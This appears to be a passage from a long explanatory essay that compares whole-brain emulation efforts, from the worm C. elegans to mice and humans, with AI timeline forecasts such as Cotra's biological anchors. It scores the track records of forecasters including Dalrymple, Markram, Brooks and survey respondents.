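The worm's row is the least reliable, because most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes. A model that instead updated every synapse 1,000 times a second, at one operation per update, would need 5 million FLOP/s, which is far less than a phone can do.

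The formula also leaves out the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. Simulating a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, like those in the 2024 fly model, takes roughly 10,000 FLOP/s, so 10¹¹ of them need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A classic model that tracks the neuron's ion channels takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. Both totals fall within Carlsmith's range.

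Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He compares this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one, which shows how many are enough, though a better design might use fewer. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. Copying a brain is a more demanding standard. Zanichelli and colleagues think a detailed model of a human brain running in real time would need exascale computing, around 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and expect memory and the links between processors to become limiting before raw speed does.

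### One neuron, seven layers

A neuron may do much more than add up its inputs. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) used a detailed computer model of a large, many-branched neuron from a rat's cortex. They fed it random signals through its synapses and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. A network needed only one hidden unit to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, but seven layers of 128 units to imitate the simulated cortical neuron. The version published in 2021 gives five to eight layers.

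Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, called NMDA. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the voltage around it, so the effect of one input depends on which neighbouring synapses are active. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) popularized the result as about 1,000 artificial neurons for each real one. The compute estimate rises by much more than a factor of 1,000, because the network has to process a stretch of recent input from every synapse every millisecond. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer version needs about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. The total for 10¹¹ neurons is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s he thought would probably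 be enough.

Carlsmith didn't raise his estimate to match. He points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and his co-authors also regard their network as an upper bound, since a smaller one might work equally well. Imitating a neuron less exactly takes much less computation. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of what a neuron's branches contribute, cites a 2003 study that predicted a similar neuron's average firing rate with a two-layer network.

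An energy calculation also makes the high figure of 2 × 10²¹ useful operations a second hard to believe. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erased just one bit, the brain would be working within a factor of four of this physical limit. Carlsmith cites an estimate that neurons and synapses use 100,000 to 100 million times the minimum energy. He doesn't consider this kind of argument conclusive.

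The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving raised more objections in the discussion under St Jules (2021), *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*. He pointed out that nobody had tried to imitate one artificial neuron with biological ones. That might also take a great many, in which case the original result would show only that the two kinds of neuron are different. He also saw no reason to think that imitating a million neurons would take a million times as much computation as imitating one.

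Steven Byrnes compared neurons to transistors. An accurate description of one transistor takes three equations with 22 parameters, but a computer's operation depends on whether the transistor is on or off. He expects a similarly simple description to be enough for the neurons behind human reasoning. He thinks worms are different because an animal with so few neurons probably uses every quirk of each one. If he is right, the seven layers suggest that emulating a worm will be hard, but they are much weaker evidence that building AGI will be.

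### From running a brain to training one

Running a trained network takes far less computing than training it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture but took 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for this difference in a 2020 report. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and would probably have to be about as capable as people. The blogger Scott Alexander goes through her reasoning in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

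Cotra began with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and assumed that engineers would be ten times less efficient than evolution, which raised the requirement to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At about 10 operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a network), the network would have 10¹⁵ parameters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had about 10¹¹. From past trends in machine learning, she estimated that training such a network would take 10³⁰ FLOP if feedback came quickly, 10³³ if it took hours, and 10³⁶ if it took years.

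Three other anchors use a child's development, evolution and the genome instead of the network's size. A child's brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up performs 10²⁴ operations. For evolution, Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds that animals with neurons have existed by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal. The last figure is for nematodes, the group of roundworms that includes *C. elegans*, because they outnumber all other animals with neurons. The genome anchor treats the information in human DNA as the parameters of a network.

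| Anchor | FLOP needed for training | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra left 10 per cent of the weight unassigned. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. But she expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two or three years, and companies to keep increasing their spending. Combining these trends, she gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

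### Is a classifier as good as a bee?

These forecasts assume that a machine with a brain's computing power would have roughly that brain's abilities. Nobody could check that for humans in 2020, but Cotra thought that image-recognition systems were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used about as much computing power as a bee's brain. An intern at Open Philanthropy then looked for a task that scientists had given to both bees and image-recognition systems.

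The bee data came from a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang and colleagues. A honeybee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. For the first three days, over about 80 rewarded visits per bee, the right choice was the picture identical to the sample. The researchers then changed the right choice to a different picture of the same type (star-shaped flower, round flower, plant stem or landscape). The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. They had done no better at matching identical pictures, so poor eyesight may have limited them more than difficulty with categories. The intern estimated that each picture looked to a bee like a grid of 20 by 20 dots.

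For the machine half of the comparison, the intern chose a 2019 image classifier built to learn new categories from a few labelled examples. The intern's estimate, which relied on many approximations, suggested that the classifier could match the bees with about a thousandth of the computing. Entering that ratio in Cotra's model moved its median from about 2050 to 2035, though the intern advised moving it only to 2045.

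The thousandfold advantage is probably a large overestimate. The classifier only classifies, while the bee also uses its computing to fly, find its way home and do everything else a bee does. The bees also weren't taught to sort pictures into categories; they worked that out from a matching game. One reviewer guessed that a transformative AI would need about a twentieth of the human brain's computing, rather than a thousandth. The bees were also better at learning from few examples, which a comparison of computing alone doesn't measure.

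Comparisons between different tasks are even worse. Cotra also noted that a DeepMind system for the video game StarCraft used about as much computing as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. Alexander questions which ability was being compared.

### Whether the anchors constrain anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary Victorian who wonders when people will build spaceships. Because the moon travels through space, the Victorian measures the moon and expects spaceships once shipbuilders can build a ship that large.

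According to Alexander, Yudkowsky also expected progress to come from new approaches that nobody could predict by extrapolating a trend. Because many people were searching for such an approach, he thought AI would come well before the 2050s.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Cotra had already moved her forecast to about 2040 by 2022. Alexander attributes the error to the forecast's assumptions about trends in computing and algorithms rather than its assumptions about brains. He relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the assumptions in Cotra's model and a later version of it with what had happened since 2020. The forecasters had expected the effective computing behind the largest AI systems to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because each year companies used 3.6 times as much computing and better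 algorithms made that computing three times as productive.

A crude calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so reaching 10³³ means growing by a factor of 10¹⁰:

at 3.6-fold a year: 10 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 = 18 years, or 2038

at 10.7-fold a year: 10 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 = 9.7 years, or about 2030

Cotra's median was later than 2038 partly because she expected spending to hit a ceiling and gave weight to more demanding anchors. Crox also got 2030 when he put the measured growth into the later version of her model.

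About three-quarters of the error in the growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude, came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra assumed that they improve by about 30 per cent a year, but the real figure was nearer 200. She relied mainly on one study of how much less computation newer image classifiers needed to match a system from 2012. That was an easy target by then, and later research found much faster progress on hard ones. She also lowered the study's figure of about 70 per cent a year, which was already far too low. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

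The same arithmetic supports part of Yudkowsky's objection. At the rate of growth since 2020, a tenfold error in the amount of computing required moves the date by only one year. Even the factor of two million from the single-neuron study would add about six years, if the computing needed for training rose in proportion. Alexander found that dropping all the anchors except the most plausible, a human brain that gets feedback within hours or days, hardly changes the forecast. So the comparisons with animals had little effect on the date, as Yudkowsky would expect. But he was wrong to distrust the trends, which have since sped up, and no new approach of the kind he had in mind has replaced them.

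With better figures for growth, Cotra's model would have produced a much earlier date than 2052, though transformative AI might still take that long.

### Where the worm's failure would go

Worms enter Cotra's calculation only through the evolution anchor, which assumes 10⁵ FLOP/s for a worm. That number could easily be wrong. At the upper end of Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a worm's neurons need 1.2 billion FLOP/s, which would raise the anchor from 10⁴¹ to about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. But the anchor has a weight of only 10 per cent, and the computation it requires was already decades out of reach, so the median forecast would hardly move. The decades of failed attempts to model the worm don't enter the calculation, because the modellers lacked measurements and knowledge, and Cotra's model is based on the number of operations.

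The method fails badly when applied to the worm itself. An ordinary desktop computer could perform about a billion operations a second by around 2000, so somebody forecasting from hardware alone would have expected an emulated worm around then.

Leaving out the failure to model the worm is mostly not a flaw in AGI forecasts. As Carlsmith describes it, training turns computing and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make, so engineers don't need the kind of understanding that worm modellers lack.

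Cotra's arithmetic is flawed because it includes the computing needed to process the training data but doesn't account for whether the data exist. The data existed for language, but they mostly don't exist for the worm's neurons and may not exist for robots that sweep floors or nurse patients. The omission therefore matters most for definitions of AGI that include physical work. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of enough computing by 2035 and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of enough data on physical tasks. The chance of having both is 35 per cent, half the forecast based on computing alone.

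## How accurate have brain modellers and AI forecasters been?

Some of the dates predicted for emulating a worm, a mouse or a human have passed, and the optimistic predictions were wrong. AI forecasts have a more mixed record, with some predicting advances far too early and others far too late.

### The worm that was due by 2014

In 2011 the programmer Jeff Kaufman looked for a working simulation of the worm *C. elegans* to learn how close anyone was to emulating people. He found three projects, none of which had got very far, and reported this on the discussion site LessWrong in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011). David Dalrymple, who was working on the worm at MIT, replied that he expected to finish in two to three years and would be extremely surprised if the problem were still unsolved in 2020. When asked to be more precise, he gave a 76 per cent probability of a complete functional simulation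 by 8 June 2014 and 99.8 per cent by the start of 2020.

A simple way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Dalrymple's forecasts scored 0.76² = 0.58 for 2014 and 0.998² = 0.996 for 2020.

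His two forecasts look even worse together. They imply a 24 per cent chance that the worm would be unsolved in mid-2014 and a 0.2 per cent chance that it would be unsolved in 2020. If it was still unsolved in mid-2014, then, the chance that it would remain so in 2020 was 0.2 ÷ 24, or 0.8 per cent. But the most likely reason for missing the first date was that the worm was harder than he thought, which would have made 2020 doubtful too.

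Other readers warned him about the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. He agreed that he was probably committing it, and added that knowing about it doesn't make it go away. One reader suggested taking 10 to 15 points off any forecast about technology. That would have lowered his forecast for 2020 to 85 to 90 per cent, with a Brier score of 0.72 to 0.81, which is still terrible. Another reader gave little thought to the worm itself and relied on how wildly optimistic doctoral students are in their first year or two. This reader put 90 per cent on there being no emulation by 2015 and scored far better, at 0.01.

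Dalrymple later wrote that if he'd had $1 million to start the project, he would not have had to cancel it when he did. In 2021 he said he still could not find any publication that combined imaging of the whole nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells, which he thought necessary. Randi and colleagues then did roughly that for the worm's head. He had correctly identified the missing measurements but expected them about a decade too early. By 2023 he was reasoning from AI timelines instead of progress on the worm. The programme in Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists his contribution as "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines".

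Kaufman was the pessimist in this exchange, and thought human emulation was probably hundreds of years off. He set out his arithmetic on his blog, in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011). People had worked on the worm for at least 15 years and would probably need ten more. He guessed that a human would take 100 times as much discovery and innovation, but that early successes would attract enough people to speed the work up tenfold:

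100 × (15 + 10) ÷ 10 = 250 years

On LessWrong, Kaufman had counted from the publication of the worm's connectome in 1986, which gave an estimate of 350 years. The starting year matters much less than the factor of 100, which was a guess. If a human needs only ten times as much innovation as a worm, the same calculation gives 25 years. A reader objected that most of the work in the Human Genome Project had gone into developing the right methods, after which progress was fast. Kaufman replied that methods developed for the worm would not carry over well to people, since worms are thin and transparent, have few inputs and outputs, and don't learn very much. He admitted this was not strong evidence.

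Although he was a pessimist, his ten-year forecast for the worm also proved too optimistic when it ran out in 2021. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) he reported that little had changed, although a news site had just announced that scientists had uploaded one. The scientists had built a robot whose connections all seemed to have a strength of either +1 or −1. He proposed a better test, which no worm model has passed. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and another group to respond in the opposite way, then scan worms from both groups and check whether each simulated worm responded as its original had.

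### A human brain in ten years

In 2006 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that his Blue Brain Project, which aimed to build a biologically accurate software replica of the brain, "may not be completed in our lifetime", as Boston University's *Mind over matter* reports. But three years later he told the audience at a TED conference that he could simulate a human brain within ten years and would send a hologram to talk to them. In 2013 the European Union awarded his Human Brain Project a huge grant.

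The Atlantic assessed Markram's forecast on its tenth anniversary, in *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019). By then the Blue Brain Project had simulated 30,000 rat neurons, about 0.15 per cent of a rat's brain. Many neuroscientists had thought the plan absurd from the start, and almost 800 of them signed a letter of protest in 2014. The article also notes that even the worm is hard to model. This is quite a sound argument about emulation, because modelling a human brain required the same kinds of data that worm modellers lacked, and far more of it.

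Markram told The Atlantic that political resistance had slowed him down. A year later, an interviewer asked him whether he had failed. He replied, according to Mackenzie's *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, that his public statements had been "more vision statements", while the grants specified narrower milestones, most of which he had met. He said he had also expected neuroscientists to start pooling their data, and they mostly hadn't. His new target was a first draft of a whole mouse brain between 2024 and 2028. The human brain was not yet on the project's roadmap. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, so another group would have to produce the mouse brain draft by 2028.

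The distinction between visions and milestones is convenient for Markram, but he may be right about how such projects get started. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary doubts that the Human Brain Project would have won its funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". If funders favour ambitious goals, a date from someone raising money is partly a bid for that money, and we shouldn't read it as a sincere estimate.

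On a loose reading of his forecast, Markram was only about five years late. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), they extrapolated the wiring from a scan of one team member's brain, taken at a resolution far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. This is not an emulation, but it could arguably count as "a simulation of the human brain" if that phrase is left undefined.

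### A mouse in two years

Eon Systems has the next deadline. When it announced its virtual fly in March 2026, the company also planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* calls this "an ambitious timeline, to put it mildly", and notes that mapping the fly's brain took nine years.

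It is hard to see how a faithful emulation could be ready by the forecast dates. A 2023 report estimated that mapping the wiring of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion in human proofreading alone. Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' survey of brain emulation, is more optimistic and thinks new methods could cut this to about five years and $100 million. Even then, a map begun in March 2026 would not be finished until about 2031. The US government's programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

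Simulating a mouse brain is easy if the wiring can be guessed. Schons estimates that about 20 graphics processors could run one made of the simplest model neurons. Eon could therefore meet its deadline with a simulation that has the right number of neurons but otherwise very little in common with a mouse brain. Even Eon's fly, which the company called "very much a work-in-progress", would fail Kaufman's test for an uploaded worm because, as Andregg conceded, it cannot form long-term memories.

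Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, in three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50. In May 2026, the Allen Institute also gave three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, but one of its researchers worked on the same survey, so this isn't independent support.

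| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram | 2009 | Human brain by 2019 | Wrong |
| Dalrymple | 2011 | Worm by 2014 (76%) or 2020 (99.8%) | Wrong |
| Kaufman | 2011 | Worm by about 2021 | Wrong |
| Kaufman | 2011 | No human upload before 2100 | Open |
| Markram | 2020 | First draft of a mouse brain by 2024 to 2028 | Open |
| Eon Systems | 2026 | Mouse brain by 2028 | Open |
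| Schons | 2026 | Fly or zebrafish by 2029 to 2034, human by the late 2040s | Open |

Every forecast in the table whose deadline has passed was too early. But a table like this will always make optimists look bad at first, because short forecasts can be tested sooner. A forecast of "within three years" can fail in three years, whereas Kaufman's claim about this century can't be confirmed until 2100 and will fail before then only if somebody uploads a person. The misses are good evidence that emulation is harder than its enthusiasts thought, but they don't show that Kaufman's estimate of 250 years was good.

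### Brooks keeps score

Forecasts of AI have the same imbalance, and Rodney Brooks's are a good example. On 1 January 2018 Brooks, a roboticist who had built insect-like robots at MIT, published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. For most of them he gave a year before which the event would not happen, and for some a year by which it would. He has graded the list every New Year's Day since and says he will continue. The table compares some of the predictions on AI and robotics with the position in late 2026.

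| Brooks's prediction in 2018 | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, by Brooks's own marking |
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within a limited part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo opened one to the public in San Francisco in 2024 |
| An AI system with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | None yet |
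| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | None yet |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | None yet |

Brooks deserves some credit for the first row, since he expected a big advance in the right years. But he expected it to go beyond deep learning, and language models are deep learning on a very large scale.

Taken literally, his prediction about the taxis was eight years too pessimistic. He has objected in his reviews that people still help such cars remotely. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving AI, raised the same concern in October 2025, saying that driverless cars were "nowhere near done" and that companies had moved the human from the car to a remote centre. But remote help may not matter to passengers, and the prediction was about a service that now exists.

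The forecasts in the animal rows haven't failed, but it is too early to expect them to. A language model with a permanent memory and a robot body might soon satisfy some judges of the mouse forecast and not others, because it is unclear what "at the level of a mouse" means.

Several famous optimists did worse by the same standard. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

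In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. That October he defended the prediction by saying that it had come true inside Anthropic and at several companies it works with. He had not clearly limited it to those companies in March, so for code in general he missed the date. But he was much closer than someone who expected AI to write hardly any code by then, and a simple count of hits and misses would not show this.

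Some optimists' longer-range forecasts look more plausible now than when they were made. Kurzweil has said since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. For most of that time the date seemed eccentric, but some professional forecasters now estimate an earlier one.

### An argument from hands

Several companies hoped to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that the robots would not become dexterous this way. He pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and that a video records nothing they detect. Engineers had spent decades learning to capture sound and images before they trained AI on them, but they had no comparable tradition for touch.

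Robots have improved since then without much sense of touch. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid, controlled by a Google DeepMind model, did well at sorting brackets in a factory, and the same model can sometimes sweep rubbish into a dustpan. Brooks would have expected trouble with such tasks, so this is progress, though still far from what human hands can do. His argument seems to hold up best for jobs that depend on feel, such as washing a patient. For those jobs it is an argument about missing data, much like the worm modellers' complaint.

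Other arguments from missing abilities have turned out to be wrong. In late 2025, sceptics commonly argued that language models could search the mathematical literature but could not come up with new ideas. Within a year, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture. A sceptic who names one missing ability makes a useful forecast, because we can tell when it is wrong, but one wrong forecast is little evidence about whether AI will gain the other abilities it lacks.

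### How AI researchers changed their minds

Surveys include many people, so they depend less on who is famous. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have repeatedly asked people who publish at the main AI conferences about two milestones. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labour", is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts put the chance of each milestone at 50 per cent.

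| Survey | Researchers | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years over the next year, after the release of ChatGPT. The sudden jump suggests that forecasters were probably not tracking progress very closely before then.

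In 2023, the researchers put the date when machines can do every task and the date when they can do every occupation 69 years apart. Yet occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Some of the researchers may have pictured different things. But if the wording of a question can move the answer by decades, neither date is very reliable.

The 2016 survey also asked AI researchers about individual tasks, and they got the order of two of them backwards, which illustrates Moravec's paradox. The median researcher expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in about six years, and expected AI to produce publishable mathematical research in more than forty. No robot met the laundry standard in 2022. The models that proved the conjecture in 2026 did so about thirty years earlier than the median forecast, although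 the survey question also required the machine to choose its own theorems.

### The forecasts of late 2026

Forecasters who work on AI full time now give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the group's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. Before the update, the forecaster with the earliest date gave only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the past the group has defined that milestone by cognitive tasks, so AI could meet it without being able to do physical tasks such as laundry.

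Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, moved its forecast for the arrival of superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*.

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. If AI helps to build better AI, progress could accelerate, and trends from earlier years would then give dates that are too late. But a speed-up in part of the work can shrink a lot by the time it reaches the whole. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of a laboratory's work ten times as fast and can't help with the rest:

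overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) = 3.6

Even if AI did that 80 per cent instantly, the laboratory would be only five times as fast. The forecast therefore depends on how soon AI takes over the remaining work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, and one laboratory's estimate isn't enough to predict that.

If AI doesn't beat top experts by the start of 2028, an author who gave it a 35 per cent chance of doing so will have a Brier score of 0.12, and one who gave it 65 per cent will have 0.42. Dalrymple's score of 0.996 would still be worse than either, because he was more confident in his forecast.

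### What neuroscientists expect

Few neuroscientists expect such rapid progress in their own field. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. It used a strict definition of emulation, which required responses indistinguishable from those of the original brain. For each animal, the table shows the median years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that an emulation of at least one individual would exist.

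| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates are less exact than they look. The neuroscientists had to choose from a list of years that went up in tens to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200, so someone whose best guess was 2112 would have had to answer 2125. Only about one in fourteen of the people contacted replied, and about a quarter of those did not finish. People who think emulation is nonsense may have been less willing to answer, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory.

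Schons's estimates are far earlier than the median neuroscientist's. He thinks an accurate emulation of a fly could exist by 2034 at the latest, a date by which the median neuroscientist is less than 10 per cent confident of one of a worm. His date for a human is more than 70 years before the neuroscientists' median. People who choose to work on emulation, as Markram did, presumably think it's feasible, and they also know more about the latest methods.

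The survey's median for the worm is compatible with the AI Futures Project's forecast. Someone who accepts both would expect AI to outdo human experts at cognitive work about 17 years before anybody emulates a worm. The survey asked neuroscientists when a model will work the way a brain does, and a machine could beat every expert at every task without working that way. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) draws the same conclusion about human brains, finding "essentially no overlap" between expert dates for emulation and for AGI.

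The dates still affect each other. The neuroscientists were not told to assume that superhuman AI would arrive in 2028, and many would surely give earlier dates if it did. The same essay suggests that human emulation could follow AGI by several years, but probably not by several months, because preparing, slicing and scanning a brain alone takes months. Schons also doubts that there will be a sudden leap, arguing that the slow steps involve handling tissue and that chemistry and physics limit their speed. The survey's date for the worm is therefore best read as a forecast for a world in which AI helps only moderately.

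### Does modelling a worm make someone a better forecaster of AI?

Evans relied on worm scientists' despair when she decided not to worry about AGI. That makes sense only if their experience is relevant to AI. It does offer some useful lessons, most obviously about the planning fallacy. Someone who has seen a three-year project remain unfinished after fifteen years is likely to ask how an AI company's earlier roadmaps turned out when judging its current one.

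Modellers also learn to distrust a good demonstration. They have seen people mistake a robot with crude, guessed connections for an uploaded worm in 2014, and a fly with ready-made walking routines for an uploaded fly in 2026. The Carboncopies Foundation worries that misleading claims of uploading could make the field lose credibility and funding, as cold fusion research did after its 1989 announcement. A modeller who sees a video of a humanoid robot will want to know what the video leaves out, such as the number of attempts.

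The most valuable lesson is probably how much missing data can hold back a simulation. In 2011 Kaufman asked Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning, about the worm. Hayworth passed on the view of David Hall, one of the chief scientists behind the worm's wiring data, that nobody should spend time simulating the animal with existing datasets, because too little was known about how its neurons and synapses work. Hall was right because he knew the data. Checking which data are missing would also help with forecasts about robots that need to learn from touch.

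Even the experts who knew the most disagreed about what to emulate. Hayworth thought that a well-mapped part of a mammal's brain, such as the retina, might be far easier to emulate than the worm. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm replied that biologists knew much more about the worm than about any part of a mammal, and that building a simulation would show them which data to collect next. Work on emulating a fly then progressed further than work on either.

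People who model worms don't learn from that work how fast a system improves when data are plentiful. A modeller may wait years for recordings of a few hundred worms, while a company that trains language models can start with much of the internet. The modeller could easily expect language models to improve far more slowly than they do. Somebody who spends years working with patch clamps also has less time to watch how language models respond to more computing power, which is what mattered most for AI forecasts after 2020.

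People who work on simple minds also disagree about AI. Dalrymple moved to planning for AI within ten years, ccli finds it bizarre that chatbots work when artificial worms don't, and Brooks is still sceptical. Moravec wrongly expected a robot with a mouse's intelligence by 2020, though he understood better than almost anyone why it would be difficult. We would expect more agreement if their shared experience pointed clearly to one date for AGI.

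The record is too short to tell whether worm modellers forecast AI any better than other people. If one forecaster is right 70 per cent of the time and another is guessing at 50 per cent, then with four forecasts each, the better forecaster will get at most two right about 35 per cent of the time, and the guesser will get at least three right about 31 per cent of the time. We would need about 93 independent forecasts from each group to detect a difference of that size reliably. Worm modellers have only a handful of scored forecasts, nearly all about worms, and these aren't independent because the same shortage of data made them all fail.

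A proper comparison would be cheap to run. Someone could ask 50 people who model simple nervous systems and 50 who train language models for probabilities on the same 40 questions, all of which would be settled within three years. Some should be questions on which the two groups' experience would lead them to expect different answers, such as whether a robot will make a bed in an unfamiliar house or whether a model will predict how a trained worm differs from an untrained one.
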